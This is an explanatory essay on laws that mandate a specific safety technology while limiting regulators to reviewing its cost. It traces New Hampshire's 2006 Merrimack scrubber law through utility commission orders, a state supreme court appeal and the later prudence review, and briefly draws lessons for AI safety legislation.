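# Laws that require a named safety technology while regulators review only its cost, and what they would mean for AI

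## The parts of a technology mandate with cost-only review

A named-technology mandate is a statute that requires a company to install a particular technical measure, usually by a fixed date, rather than just achieve a result. Some mandates come with cost-only review, in which the regulator may judge how the company spent the money but not whether the measure should be installed. For example, a state legislature might order the owner of a coal-fired power plant to install a scrubber, a unit that washes pollutants out of the flue gas, within several years. The company raises the money and builds it. Once the scrubber is running, the state utility commission, which sets electricity prices, reviews the spending and decides how much customers will repay through their bills and how much the company's owners must absorb. The best-documented case is a 2006 New Hampshire law that required a scrubber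 at the Merrimack coal plant to catch mercury.

AI bills now name particular safety techniques, such as shutdown capability or location checks on chips, while researchers are still studying how well those techniques work. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that many AI safety practices are still at an early stage, and they warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated.

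The arrangement has five working parts:

1. The named measure settles the method. It takes the comparison with other filters, another fuel or closing the plant out of the company's hands, at least on the face of the law.
2. The deadline turns that choice into a construction schedule. Suppliers can read the date too, and they know that the buyer cannot wait for a better price.
3. The public-interest finding is a formal decision that the project serves the public. Where a utility would otherwise need that finding from its commission before changing a plant, a legislature can write the finding into the statute itself and leave the commission nothing to approve. The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission's *Investigation of PSNH's Installation of Scrubber Technology at Merrimack Station* (2008) turned on this point (PSNH, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, owned the plant).
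4. The cost-recovery clause entitles the company to collect from customers whatever it spent prudently.
5. The limited reviewer is the commission, which keeps only the power to check the spending afterwards and to settle how customers pay.

Many laws name equipment and dates. This arrangement differs in combining a public-interest finding with a regulator whose review is limited. An ordinary review of utility spending covers more. *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s* (Burns, Poling and colleagues, 1985), a study written for the state commissions, lists the decisions to build a plant and to continue building it among the things a commission can examine. A mandate largely removes both decisions from review, leaving the commission to examine how the project was managed.

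### How a utility gets its money back

An electric utility is usually a monopoly, so a commission sets its prices based on how much revenue the utility needs in a year. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the association of state utility commissions, gives the basic formula for that revenue as the rate of return times the rate base, plus operating costs, depreciation and taxes. The rate base is the value of the long-lived assets that serve customers, such as power plants and wires, less the depreciation the company has already charged. Customers repay operating costs with no markup. The owners make their profit on the rate base, at a rate the commission authorizes but does not guarantee.

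Suppose a scrubber costs $100 million and the commission spreads the cost evenly over twenty years. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018) calculates a return of 8.30 percent for a hypothetical utility, a weighted average of what its shareholders and lenders require. At that rate, customers pay back $5 million of the capital in the first year, plus an $8.3 million return. In the second year $95 million is outstanding, so the return falls to about $7.9 million, and it keeps falling until the asset has no value left on the books. Now suppose the commission traces $20 million of the cost to a bad decision, such as signing a contract without seeking bids, and refuses to pass that sum on to customers, which is called a disallowance.

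| | Commission accepts the full cost | Commission disallows $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the rate base at the start | $100 million | $80 million |
| Depreciation, first year | $5.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Return at 8.30 percent, first year | $8.3 million | $6.6 million |
| Customers pay, first year | $13.3 million | $10.6 million |
| Customers pay, over twenty years | $187 million | $150 million |

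(The figures leave out taxes and running costs and do not discount later years.) A $20 million disallowance thus costs the company about $37 million in revenue over the life of the scrubber. Baumol and Sidak, in *The Pig in the Python*, describe the same double loss, in which the utility recovers neither the capital it spent on a disallowed asset nor any return.

The test in most disputes of this sort is prudence. A decision was prudent if a skilled manager could reasonably have made it, given what the manager knew or could have known at the time. Burns and colleagues insist that only decisions, not power plants or costs, can be prudent or imprudent, so an "imprudent overrun" means an overrun caused by an imprudent decision. Commissions presume that the company acted prudently until a challenger brings evidence that raises serious doubt. The company then has to prove that it did.

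The test's hindsight rule bars a commission from judging a decision by what people learned later. Florida's commission broke this rule in the 1980s, after a hook failed at the Crystal River nuclear plant and dropped a 2,000-pound test weight onto fuel assemblies. The commission found the company imprudent for not having checked the hook, but the state's supreme court threw out the finding as hindsight. Burns and colleagues drew guidelines from cases like this one, which say that a bad outcome can justify opening an inquiry but cannot decide it. They also found that some commissions did judge by outcomes.

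The other common test is "used and useful", which concerns the asset rather than the decision. According to *Electricity Regulation in the US*, an asset is used if it is providing service, and useful if costs would be higher or service worse without it. States interpret the phrase differently. Burns and colleagues report that in Michigan, a facility in service counted as used and useful with no further test.

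The used-and-useful test fits safety equipment awkwardly, since a scrubber neither lowers the cost of electricity nor makes the supply more reliable. Pennsylvania's legislature enacted a strict version of the test in 1982 but exempted investments needed to improve environmental conditions or safety at existing plants. Under a reading like Michigan's, a device passes if it is running. Once a statute specifies which device to install, neither the prudence test nor the used-and-useful test measures how well that device protects anyone.

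The two tests, whether spending was prudent and whether the plant is in use, can produce opposite results for the same spending. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) concerned Pennsylvania utilities that joined a venture in 1967 to build seven nuclear units and dropped four of them in 1980, after the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island. A state investigation found their decisions reasonable and prudent at every stage. A 1982 state law still barred the utilities from charging customers for the four plants, because the plants never ran. Duquesne Light lost $35 million, about 1.9 percent of a rate base of nearly $1.8 billion. The Court upheld the result because the company's rates as a whole still gave it a fair return.

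The utilities had also complained that the legislature was interfering with the commission's work of balancing the interests of customers and investors. The Court dismissed this briefly, reasoning that a legislature can set utility rates itself and so can give its commission specific instructions. That reasoning would seem to cover an instruction to review only costs.

### Performance standards and standards that an agency can revise

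A legislature that wants less mercury in the air can set a performance standard, which fixes the result and leaves the method to the company, instead of a design standard, which names a technology such as a scrubber. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, a summary of a workshop of officials and researchers, give the example of a rule that vegetation beside a railway must stay at least three feet from the track, which the railway may meet by mowing, spraying or paving. They treat performance standards and design standards as two ends of a spectrum, since a performance standard for a single pump can leave an engineer hardly more freedom than a design standard would.

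Another approach is to have an expert agency study the technology and set the standard. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, statutes of this type require the agency to find out which controls are technically and economically achievable for an industry and to set the standard at the most protective feasible level. The federal version for new industrial plants is section 111 of the Clean Air Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*. Under it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identifies the best system of emission reduction that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account, and sets the limit at the emissions level a plant could achieve with that system. A company may meet the limit by other means, because the Act generally bars the agency from requiring a particular system.

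EPA may prescribe equipment only when it cannot feasibly set or enforce a limit, for instance because measuring the emissions is impracticable. Even then, it must accept any alternative that a company shows to be at least equivalent, and it must return to a limit as soon as one becomes feasible. It must also review its standards at least every eight years, unless it finds that a review would serve no purpose. If a state governor presents evidence of a better demonstrated technology, EPA must give a decision within three months. A statute that only names a device includes none of these requirements unless the legislature adds them.

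Federal regulation of mercury from existing coal plants, under the neighboring section 112, shows how this process works in practice. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes its history. EPA did the underlying research in the 1990s and issued its first standards in 2012, after years of litigation. In 2020 it reviewed them and changed nothing. In 2024 it tightened two limits, saying that control technology had improved. One was the limit on filterable particulate matter (particles that a filter can catch), which EPA regulates as a way to control arsenic, lead and other toxic metals. The other was the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. In February 2026 EPA repealed both changes, arguing that the particle limit cost too much for the small risk that remained and that the lignite limit rested on data from two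 unrepresentative plants. Critics replied that the agency had cited new policy preferences but no new facts about the technology, and that by its own findings 93 percent of the industry already met the 2024 particle limit.

### Why a legislature might name the device anyway

That history is a fair part of the case for a named-technology mandate. New Hampshire passed its mercury law six years before the first federal mercury standards for power plants. State approval can also be slow. The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission noted that the only earlier case under its approval statute had taken a year and a half. The commission ruled in a little over five months, and an appeal took up the rest. If that case is typical, a legislature that wants to act quickly saves the most time by not requiring an approval that opponents could challenge in court.

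Burns and colleagues warned that regular, strict disallowances could lead utilities to invest as little as possible and could raise their cost of capital. A scrubber brings in no new customers, so a company that doubts it will recover its money has a strong reason to delay the project. A recovery clause removes much of that doubt by moving risk onto customers. NARUC cautions, in discussing surcharges on bills, that guaranteed recovery of an expense can weaken a utility's incentive to control it.

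Another reason to name the device in the law is distrust of the agency. Some participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarize feared that as the analysis behind a standard grows more complex, government will accept the regulated firms' own analysis too readily. A legislature that names the device avoids years of argument over that analysis and protects the requirement from the next administration's appointees. But this helps only if the legislature chose well, and the same firms can lobby legislators, who usually have fewer engineers to check the firms' claims.

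The choice of standard also depends on the hazard. An inspector can see whether a scrubber is there, but nobody can directly measure how well a plant would perform in a rare accident, so a performance standard for such an event relies on a model's predictions. Coglianese and colleagues report the view that design standards may be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. Some firms, especially small ones, would also rather be told exactly what to do. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese 2017) urges governments to be frank about what can go wrong with performance standards. At the workshop, several participants thought performance standards were probably preferable in the vast majority of situations, but the organizers searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world without finding one systematic study that compared the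 two approaches.

The standard objection to naming a technology is that the law will still require the device that looked best when legislators voted, even if engineers find a cheaper filter or the chosen one catches less than its makers promised. How much this matters depends on the condition about existing technology. A legislature gives up little by committing to a mature device, but the important evidence about an unproven one arrives after enactment, and cost-only review keeps the commission from acting on it.

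Legislators can amend the law, and New Hampshire's law required the company to report to a legislative committee every year. But an amendment needs a new majority, and by the time there is one, the company may have spent most of the money. Coglianese and colleagues describe a milder remedy, the equivalency clause, which names a technology but lets a firm use something else if it can show comparable performance.

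## How New Hampshire fixed the technology and the date

New Hampshire first tried to cut mercury from its coal plants with a performance standard. In March 2005 the state Senate passed Senate Bill 128, which the Department of Environmental Services, the state's pollution regulator, had requested. The bill, *An Act relative to the establishment of emissions reduction standards* (New Hampshire General Court, 2005), covered PSNH's two coal-burning plants, Merrimack Station in Bow and Schiller Station in Portsmouth. It limited their combined mercury emissions to 50 pounds a year from July 2009 and 24 pounds a year from July 2013, but did not require any particular equipment. If PSNH could not meet the limit, the department had to recommend to the legislature other ways of complying.

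PSNH called the limits impossible. The Associated Press (2005) reported that the two plants emitted about 120 pounds of mercury a year and that the company was working toward a federal guideline of 50 pounds by 2018. Its president, Gary Long, planned to test carbon injection at Merrimack that summer. In this method, the plant blows powdered activated carbon into the flue gas, where mercury sticks to it, and then collects the powder with its dust. If the results were poor, PSNH could install a scrubber for $200 million, plus $30 million a year to run it. Long was not sure that even a scrubber would be enough, and said the company might run Merrimack until the rule took effect and then close it. The department's chief air scientist, Jeff Underhill, replied that a plant in Georgia had cut its mercury by 80 percent with carbon injection. An 80 percent cut from 120 pounds would leave 24 pounds,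 exactly the bill's limit for 2013, though the New Hampshire plants might not match Georgia's result.

Nobody knew what the bill would cost. The department and PSNH gave preliminary figures of $7 million to $76 million in capital spending to meet the 2009 limit at both plants. The commission reported these figures but had not analyzed them, and it expected the 2013 limit to require more spending. It could not predict whether PSNH would install equipment, run the plants less or close them, because the bill left that choice to the company. PSNH argued in NH Business Review that the bill could add hundreds of millions of dollars to its production costs, and that its plants accounted for only about 19 percent of the mercury emitted in the state.

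### The 2006 law

The following year, the New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the reduction of mercury emissions* (2006) repealed the state's existing provision for an annual mercury cap and specified what PSNH had to build. The act took effect on June 8, 2006. Colburn and Walz, in a briefing for the website Citizens Count, trace it to negotiations among legislators, PSNH and environmental groups.

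| | Senate Bill 128 (2005) | The 2006 law |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the two plants | 50 pounds a year from July 2009, 24 pounds from July 2013 | 80 percent less than the mercury in the coal, from July 2013 |
| Method | The company's choice | A wet scrubber at Merrimack, operating by July 1, 2013 |
| Credits toward the limit | None | Credits the company earned itself, but none it bought |
| If the company missed the limit | The department recommended alternatives to the legislature | The company used its credits, then submitted a plan to the department |
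| Cost recovery | No special provision | "All prudent costs" |

The 2006 law required an 80 percent cut from the amount of mercury in the coal, while the earlier bill's final limit of 24 pounds was an 80 percent cut from stack emissions. A plant's ash and existing filters capture some of the coal's mercury, so the 2006 limit allowed at least as many pounds of emissions and probably more.

PSNH had called 24 pounds impossible, but it had good reason to accept these terms. Under Senate Bill 128, PSNH would have had to pick a method, persuade the commission to approve it and bear the risk that it failed. In the new law, the legislature dropped the 2009 limit, picked the method itself and gave PSNH a right to recover what it prudently spent.

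### What the eight sections require

The law occupies sections 125-O:11 to 125-O:18 of the state code, the Revised Statutes Annotated (RSA). Section 11, which sets out the legislature's findings, requires "the best known commercially available technology" at Merrimack. It then fixes the choice by adopting the department's determination that this technology is a wet flue gas desulphurization system, and section 12 defines "scrubber technology" as that system. Engineers developed this equipment to remove sulfur, and the legislature counted the cuts in sulfur dioxide and fine particles among its benefits. The department had weighed the scrubber's costs against the pollution it would remove, but the law did not require it to repeat that comparison if the costs changed.

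The legislature also found that the scrubber would reduce mercury "with reasonable costs to consumers", and that installing it was in the public interest of the state's citizens and the plants' customers. These two findings mattered most in the later dispute. The legislature did not specify what amount would be "reasonable" and provided no remedy if the costs turned out to be unreasonable.

Section 11 ends by calling the requirements "an integrated strategy of non-severable components". Legislatures more often include a severability clause, so that if a court strikes down one part of a law, the rest stays in force. The New Hampshire wording reads like the terms of a settlement in which nobody may keep only the parts they like. A later legislature could still amend the law, but anyone who proposed a cost cap could expect opponents to say it broke the settlement.

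Section 13 required PSNH to have the scrubber operating by July 1, 2013, and separately to cut total mercury emissions from the two plants by 80 percent. The emissions limit is a performance standard, but PSNH could not choose how to meet it, because meeting it another way would not have satisfied the duty to install the scrubber. Before 2013 the company also had to test other mercury controls and use them where practicable. If a test had shown carbon injection removing 80 percent of the mercury, PSNH would have earned credits for the early reductions but would still have had to build the scrubber.

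Under the same section, if the scrubber removed more than 80 percent, the department would work out the highest rate the plant could sustain and write that rate into its operating permit. If emissions stayed above the limit, PSNH could draw on its saved credits. Once those ran out, it had 30 days to submit a plan for repairs or additions that would bring it into compliance within a year, and it was in violation unless the department approved the plan.

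Sections 14 and 15 required PSNH to sample its coal every month for a year and run at least four stack tests on each of three generating units. Its report on the mercury in the coal was due in September 2007, 15 months after the law took effect. The legislature therefore fixed both the device and the percentage before anyone had measured the baseline by the method the law required.

Section 16 rewards early and extra mercury reductions, but not building the scrubber cheaply. PSNH earned 1.5 credits for every pound of mercury it kept out of the air before July 2008, 1.25 credits per pound from then through 2010, and 1.1 from 2011 until the deadline. After the deadline, it earned credits for cuts beyond 80 percent, starting at half a credit per pound and rising to 1.5 credits for reductions of 90 percent or more. It could save the credits for a year when its reductions fell short or, after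 July 2013, exchange each one for 55 tons of sulfur dioxide allowances, within an annual limit. At the highest early rate, keeping one pound of mercury out of the air earned enough credits for 82.5 tons of allowances.

Section 13 provided for oversight during construction by requiring PSNH to send legislators an annual report, starting in June 2007, with "any updated cost information". The law did not require legislators to act on the report. The reporting requirement is still in force, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Compliance*, the current text of section 13, differs from the 2006 version only in who receives the reports.

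Under Section 17, PSNH could ask the department for a variance, either a later date or a different level of mercury reduction on grounds such as a fuel disruption or "technological or economic infeasibility". The department had to consult the commission before ruling on a different level. But only the plant's owner could apply for a variance, so neither the commission nor a customer could request one.

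Section 18 entitles a regulated utility to recover "all prudent costs of complying" with the law in a manner the commission approves. PSNH would collect the money through its default service charge, the price customers pay for power if they have not chosen another supplier. The law sets no maximum cost.

### The commission asks what it may decide

On August 7, 2008, PSNH's parent company, Northeast Utilities, disclosed in a quarterly filing with the federal securities regulator that the scrubber would cost $457 million, 83 percent more than the original estimate of $250 million. The commission learned of the increase from that filing and opened an inquiry two weeks later. It asked PSNH for a detailed cost estimate and a comparison of electricity rates with and without Merrimack.

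The commission also noticed that it might have no power to act on the answers. A 2003 statute, RSA 369-B:3-a, allowed PSNH to modify a power plant if the commission found the change to be in the public interest of PSNH's retail customers. In the 2006 law, the legislature had already declared the scrubber to be in the public interest. The commission asked PSNH for a legal memorandum on the conflict and invited another from the Office of Consumer Advocate, which represents residential customers. Governor John Lynch, a state senator and a council of construction unions wrote to urge a quick review. An environmental group, a ratepayers' group and TransCanada, which owned competing hydroelectric dams, asked the commission to open the case to the public.

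PSNH argued that the two statutes did not conflict, because the legislature had already made the finding that the 2003 statute called for. If they did conflict, it argued, the later and more specific one controlled. The company acknowledged that section 13 made the project contingent on "all necessary permits and approvals", but said the commission's approval was no longer necessary. It argued that the commission could review the design and installation for prudence afterwards, and that the annual reports showed the legislature meant to supervise construction itself.

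The Consumer Advocate also saw no conflict, but reached the opposite conclusion. The legislature had not repealed the 2003 statute, and courts presume that legislators know existing law and intend a new statute to fit with it. PSNH therefore had to obey both statutes, so the commission's approval was among the necessary approvals. The Consumer Advocate added that PSNH would probably need to borrow for the project, and that the commission had to decide whether the purpose of any loan served the public good.

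In Order 24,898, issued on September 19, 2008, the New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission first considered whether it could apply both statutes. It concluded that "installing" a scrubber was "modifying" a plant, because it had earlier treated a new wood-burning boiler at Schiller as a modification and saw no difference here. The two statutes therefore covered the same thing. They also protected overlapping groups. The 2003 statute concerned PSNH's retail customers, and the 2006 law concerned the state's citizens and the plants' customers, a larger group that included those retail customers. The legislature's finding thus covered everything the commission could have decided, and only one of the statutes could apply.

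The commission held that the 2006 law prevailed because it was newer and dealt with one device at one plant. It found it unreasonable to think that legislators had declared the scrubber in the public interest, set a strict timetable and offered rewards for finishing early, yet expected the commission to study the question again and perhaps disagree. Senate records from April 2006 showed that the finance committee had concentrated on how soon PSNH could finish. Section 18 also applied the 2003 statute if PSNH sold the plants, a provision legislators would hardly have needed if the statute applied anyway.

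The higher estimate did not change the result. The commission called the legislature's finding "unconditional" and noted that the law did not cap costs or rates and had no procedure for considering another technology or closing the plant. PSNH also did not need approval for its financing before construction began. That left the commission to decide later which costs were prudent and how customers would pay them.

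On the whole, this is a convincing reading of a law full of deadlines, but some of the wording counts against it. Section 13 told PSNH to make its initial filings with the department "and the public utilities commission, if applicable". It also encouraged regulators to give "due consideration" to the legislature's public-interest finding. A regulator can give a finding due consideration only if it has something left to decide. TransCanada made this argument when it asked for a rehearing, and the commission never answered it directly. The legislature may have meant the words for other agencies, such as those that issue environmental permits, and "if applicable" could mean that the commission had no role.

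### The request for a rehearing

Stonyfield Farm, H&L Instruments and Great American Dining, three businesses that bought electricity in the state, joined TransCanada in October 2008. They argued that the legislature had judged a $250 million scrubber reasonable and had never considered one at $457 million. They wanted the commission to compare the project with alternatives and to count the future cost of complying with other environmental laws.

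In Order 24,914, issued on November 12, 2008, the New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission refused to read a $250 million limit into the law, because the legislature could have set a limit and had not. Such a limit would have made the public-interest finding lapse at the first dollar above it, and PSNH would then have needed the commission's permission. The commission conceded that including some way of dealing with rising estimates might have been better policy, but it said it could not give itself a power that the law had left out.

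The businesses also argued that letting the legislature decide what was in the public interest violated the separation of powers in the state constitution. The commission replied that the legislature had created it and given it all its authority over utilities, so the legislature could also take back the power to make a decision.

The commission could not make PSNH apply for a variance, but its order said that the variance section was relevant to prudence. In a later case, opponents could argue that PSNH had been imprudent to go ahead given the higher estimate and the foreseeable cost of other regulations. This is hard to square with the rest of the ruling. The commission had just held that it could not decide whether PSNH should build the scrubber, yet it was prepared to hear arguments that a prudent company would have tried to avoid building it. How much those arguments would help the opponents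 depended on the prudence case, which was still years away.

### The appeal

The three businesses appealed to the state's highest court. PSNH responded that they had no standing, meaning that the ruling had not injured them in a way that entitled them to sue. The commission had already rejected a similar objection from PSNH, that customers who disliked the scrubber's cost could switch to another supplier. The commission reasoned that competitors set their prices with PSNH's default rate in mind, so an increase in that rate could also affect customers who switched.

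On August 5, 2009, the New Hampshire Supreme Court sided with PSNH in *Appeal of Stonyfield Farm, Inc. & a.*, dismissing the appeal without considering whether the commission had read the statutes correctly. The court contrasted two of its earlier decisions. In one, customers could challenge a rate plan because the plan itself would raise their bills. In the other, customers could not challenge special contracts between PSNH and some industrial users, because any harm would reach them only through a later rate case. The court held that the scrubber ruling was like the contracts, because the commission had interpreted some statutes but had not yet charged anyone.

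The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission had noted, in its comments on Senate Bill 128, that PSNH could pass on the cost of plant additions only once they were used and useful. If customers had to wait for a rate decision before they could appeal, the scrubber would already be running. A court could still have ruled for them then, but the construction money would already have been spent. Two other companies, Freedom Logistics and Halifax-American Energy, had asked the commission in November 2008 to investigate the modifications at Merrimack. The commission denied their request on September 1, 2009, in *Petition for Investigation into Modifications at Merrimack Station* (2009).

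### The bills of 2009

Only the legislature could now reconsider the scrubber without PSNH's cooperation. The department could grant relief only if the company asked for it, and the commission could review the spending only afterwards. Legislators could change the technology, postpone the date, cap the cost or return the decision to the commission, and in early 2009 they had bills before them that would have reopened the matter.

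Senate Bill 152 proposed a new review of the project. Gary Hirshberg, the head of Stonyfield Farm, argued for reconsidering it in HuffPost's *Do we really want to give Big Coal a Blank Check*. He said customers would be paying for twentieth-century technology at a plant more than 40 years old, and that the plant's emissions made up 20 percent of the state's carbon footprint.

House Bill 496, the New Hampshire General Court's *An Act establishing a limit on the amount of cost recovery* (2009), would have replaced "all prudent costs" in section 18 with "prudent costs up to $250,000,000", without changing the duty to build the scrubber. At the new estimate, PSNH's owners would have had to absorb $207 million even if the company had managed the project perfectly.

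The *Union Leader*, a New Hampshire newspaper, said in an editorial that this made no sense. It predicted, as quoted in NH Watchdog's *Utility players* (2009), that a cap would end the project, put the plant in breach of the emissions rules and force it to close, leaving PSNH to buy power elsewhere. That assumes PSNH would have closed the plant before spending $207 million of its owners' money, which is plausible, since the cap would have barred it from recovering that sum from customers. The objection also shows the weakness of adding a cap late. PSNH would have known how much risk it was accepting if the cap had been set in 2006, but a cap added in 2009 would have changed the terms when the company was already carrying out the legislature's order.

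Neither bill became law, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Cost Recovery* (2006), the current text of section 18, still allows recovery of "all prudent costs". The legislators of 2009 knew about the $457 million estimate, so they may have decided that the scrubber was worth the higher price. But the bills' failure is weak evidence of that, because PSNH and its supporters only had to stop a bill in one chamber.

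## What a prudence review examines

After both bills failed, PSNH kept building, and the scrubber began operating in September 2011, nearly two years before the deadline. That November the commission opened docket DE 11-250 to decide how much of the cost customers would repay. It resolved the case in July 2016 with Order 25,920, the New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission's *Order Approving Settlement Agreements* (2016). The parties argued so much over the meaning of the 2006 law and access to documents that the commission issued more than 20 orders during the case.

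PSNH could collect some money before the case ended. In April 2012 the commission set a temporary rate of 0.98 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $5.90 a month for a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours. The rate covered the costs PSNH had deferred since September and part of the estimated capital cost. The rest built up on the company's books while the case continued.

### The New Hampshire test

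A New Hampshire statute bars the state's Public Utilities Commission from letting a utility earn a return on equipment until the commission has found that equipment prudent, used and useful. Earlier cases define "prudent", and the commission summarized them in Order 25,920. In 1986 the state's supreme court held that the rate base must exclude any investment that was "foreseeably wasteful when made". In another case that year, the court held that prudence depends on what due care required when the company planned and made the investment.

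In 1990 the commission added that a utility does not have to make the correct choice, which only hindsight can reveal, as long as its decision falls within a "range of reasonableness". In 1996 it added that managers must show the care expected of "highly trained and compensated specialists", which is a stricter standard than that of a "reasonable person".

These rules can conflict. The range of reasonableness favors the company, because a decision can fall within it even if it turns out badly or looks worse than another option. The specialist standard is more demanding about how managers reach a decision, including what they find out first. A manager who makes a defensible choice without investigating it properly meets the first standard but arguably fails the second, and the scrubber case eventually centered on such a manager.

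The commission found a wastewater system easier to judge. In November 2010 the EPA objected to PSNH's plan to discharge the scrubber's treated wastewater into the Merrimack River. PSNH added a second treatment system for $36.4 million so that it could start the scrubber without waiting for an amended permit. By the time of the hearing, PSNH was asking the EPA to let it bypass that system. The commission held that the company's later plans did not matter to prudence, because the decision to build had been reasonable when PSNH made it.

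### The dispute over scope

TransCanada used discovery to try to find out how PSNH had decided to build the scrubber. In discovery, each side can demand documents and written answers from the other. TransCanada asked for PSNH's economic analyses and fuel price forecasts, and asked whether the company had considered seeking a variance. PSNH replied that the legislature had made the decision, not the company. "The law is not discretionary", it wrote, and it argued that the forecasts were therefore irrelevant. The commission had to decide what the review covered before it could rule on what PSNH had to hand over.

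The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission first ruled against the company in Order 25,445, *Order Regarding TransCanada's Motions to Compel* (2012). It relied on the clause that allowed a variance for "technological or economic infeasibility". Because the cost estimate had risen so much, PSNH could have argued that an 80 percent cut was no longer available at a reasonable cost to consumers. It could have asked for a smaller cut, or none at Merrimack while it applied to retire the plant, which would have ended the plant's mercury emissions.

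The commission supported this by arguing that if the law required a scrubber whatever the cost, a utility could install one costing "many billions", which no legislature could have meant. PSNH answered that the legislature had kept the power to stop the project. The commission's argument is strongest when the price jumps too suddenly for legislators to act, but in this case they had time to consider two bills.

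Order 25,445 also used the hindsight rule to limit the evidence PSNH had to provide. PSNH had to produce economic analyses only up to September 2011, when the scrubber was substantially complete, and did not have to explain how it would comply with a federal air pollution rule issued in 2012.

The other limit concerned what legislators had been told about the scrubber's cost. The engineering firm Sargent & Lundy had prepared the early estimate. A consultant's report described it as "conceptual" and "not site specific", meaning that the firm had not designed the scrubber for Merrimack, and the price included no specific guarantee of mercury removal. TransCanada asked whether PSNH had ever told state officials this. The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission refused to make PSNH answer, even though legislators had relied on a finding of "reasonable costs" when they made the scrubber compulsory.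 The commission did not want to examine "the thought process of elected representatives". PSNH had already produced the estimate, and the commission had ordered it to produce its letters to state officials about the law.

PSNH asked for a rehearing and quoted the commission's earlier orders, including the 2008 ruling that allowed neither another technology nor the plant's retirement. PSNH said the commission had also ruled in 2009 that the company had no discretion over whether to build. It argued that a variance could change only the date or the required percentage, and that nobody could judge whether 80 percent was feasible until the scrubber was running. It also said it was unfair for the commission to announce, after PSNH had built the scrubber, that the company had been free not to build it.

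In May 2013, the New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission partly reversed itself in Order 25,506, *Order Granting Motion for Rehearing in Part*. It admitted that it had noticed the contradiction only when PSNH pointed it out, and it withdrew its ruling that PSNH could have used the variance clause to retire the plant instead of installing the scrubber. But it still required PSNH to hand over its economic analyses, because utilities always have a duty of good management.

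The law had already made the decision, so it was unclear what was left for PSNH to manage well. The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission answered that July in Order 25,546, which it later quoted in its final ruling. PSNH had to install the scrubber if it remained the owner and operator of Merrimack, but it did not have to remain so. The 2006 law allowed for a sale of the plant, and the 2003 statute, whose approval requirement the commission had set aside in 2008, still let PSNH retire it. Order 25,565, in August 2013, added that no utility may "proceed blindly" in managing its assets.

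Under this reading, the scrubber remained compulsory for anyone who kept running the plant, as PSNH had argued, but TransCanada could still argue that PSNH should have stopped running it. The commission could weigh installing the scrubber against closing the plant, though not against installing a different filter. The review had appeared to cover only construction costs, but it now included whether to keep a plant running, which is one of the largest decisions a utility makes.

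This argument is legally stronger than the one about the variance, because a law that tells a plant's owner what to install does not usually forbid the owner to sell or close the plant. But it was harsh on PSNH. What its managers could have known should include what the commission had told them about the law, and in early 2009 they had an order that ruled out retirement as a means of complying. The commission had also warned them in November 2008 that opponents could later challenge the decision to go ahead despite the higher estimate, so a cautious company would have worked out what closing the plant meant for customers, if only to protect itself.

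### The gap between gas and coal prices

PSNH had done part of that work in the summer of 2008, when the estimate rose to $457 million. It compared the cost of generating electricity at Merrimack with the scrubber installed to the cost of buying electricity elsewhere. Much of that other electricity came from plants that burn natural gas, so the result depended on fuel prices. PSNH concluded that Merrimack would be cheaper as long as gas cost at least $5.29 more than coal, presumably per million British thermal units, the unit the parties used to quote gas prices.

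The analysis assumed a gas price of $11, rising by 2.5 percent thereafter. TransCanada objected that $11 was the price PSNH was paying at the time, not a forecast, and that it conflicted with a resource plan PSNH had filed in 2007. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), a New England environmental group, objected that PSNH had not considered selling or closing the plant and had ignored the customers who were leaving for other suppliers. PSNH recovered the cost of the scrubber through its default rate, so each departure left fewer customers to pay for it.

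By the spring of 2009, gas prices, demand for electricity and the value of sulfur dioxide credits had all fallen. PSNH did not redo its calculation, but it had a study of what cancelling the project would cost. The study put the sunk costs at $128 million as of March 2009, which left about $329 million of the estimated $457 million still to be spent.

Most of the money was still avoidable in 2009, so PSNH had a real choice about whether to continue. But $128 million could not be recovered, so the scrubber had to justify only the remaining $329 million, and a smaller gap between gas and coal prices might have been enough to do that. An updated analysis could have tested this, and it might even have helped the company.

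The Consumer Advocate's witness, Mr. Kahal, accepted the 2008 analysis and criticized only what PSNH did afterward. He testified that the company should have updated its figures after three, six and nine months, especially because the scrubber would make up about a third of its assets. CLF's witness, Dr. Stanton, also thought PSNH had a duty to update its analysis in the spring of 2009. The parent company's own manual for large capital projects provided for financial updates during construction, and opponents questioned PSNH's witnesses about this at length. The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission noted that PSNH's closing brief never addressed whether the company had a duty to update.

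PSNH instead offered a study that NERA Economic Consulting had prepared in 2014, five years after the decision. NERA used information available in 2008 and 2009 to compare the predicted cost of power from Merrimack with the cost of building a new gas plant or buying power on the wholesale market, under several assumptions about fuel and energy prices. Merrimack with the scrubber saved customers money under some assumptions and cost them more under others. PSNH argued that the assumptions that produced savings were reasonable, so continuing the project had been prudent.

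CLF's witness ran five similar analyses, also using information from 2009. The scrubber paid off in only one, which assumed high gas prices and low costs for future environmental rules, a combination CLF called unreasonable. The Sierra Club, another environmental group, thought PSNH should have expected further expenses at Merrimack, including the costs of cooling water equipment and greenhouse gas limits.

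Both experts knew by 2014 what had happened to gas prices, and each worked for a party with a stake in the answer. Using only 2009 information keeps later prices out of the model, but someone still has to choose among that year's forecasts, and it is hard to do that without being influenced by how prices turned out. An analysis done in 2009 would not have had this problem. The lack of one hurt the company's opponents at least as much as it hurt the company, because they had to show what it would have found.

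TransCanada refused orders to hand over its affiliates' fuel price forecasts, so in July 2014 the commission struck out parts of its witness's testimony. Evidence at the hearing then suggested that PSNH also had forecasts it had not produced. The commission accepted that PSNH had searched in good faith, but told it to improve its document system.

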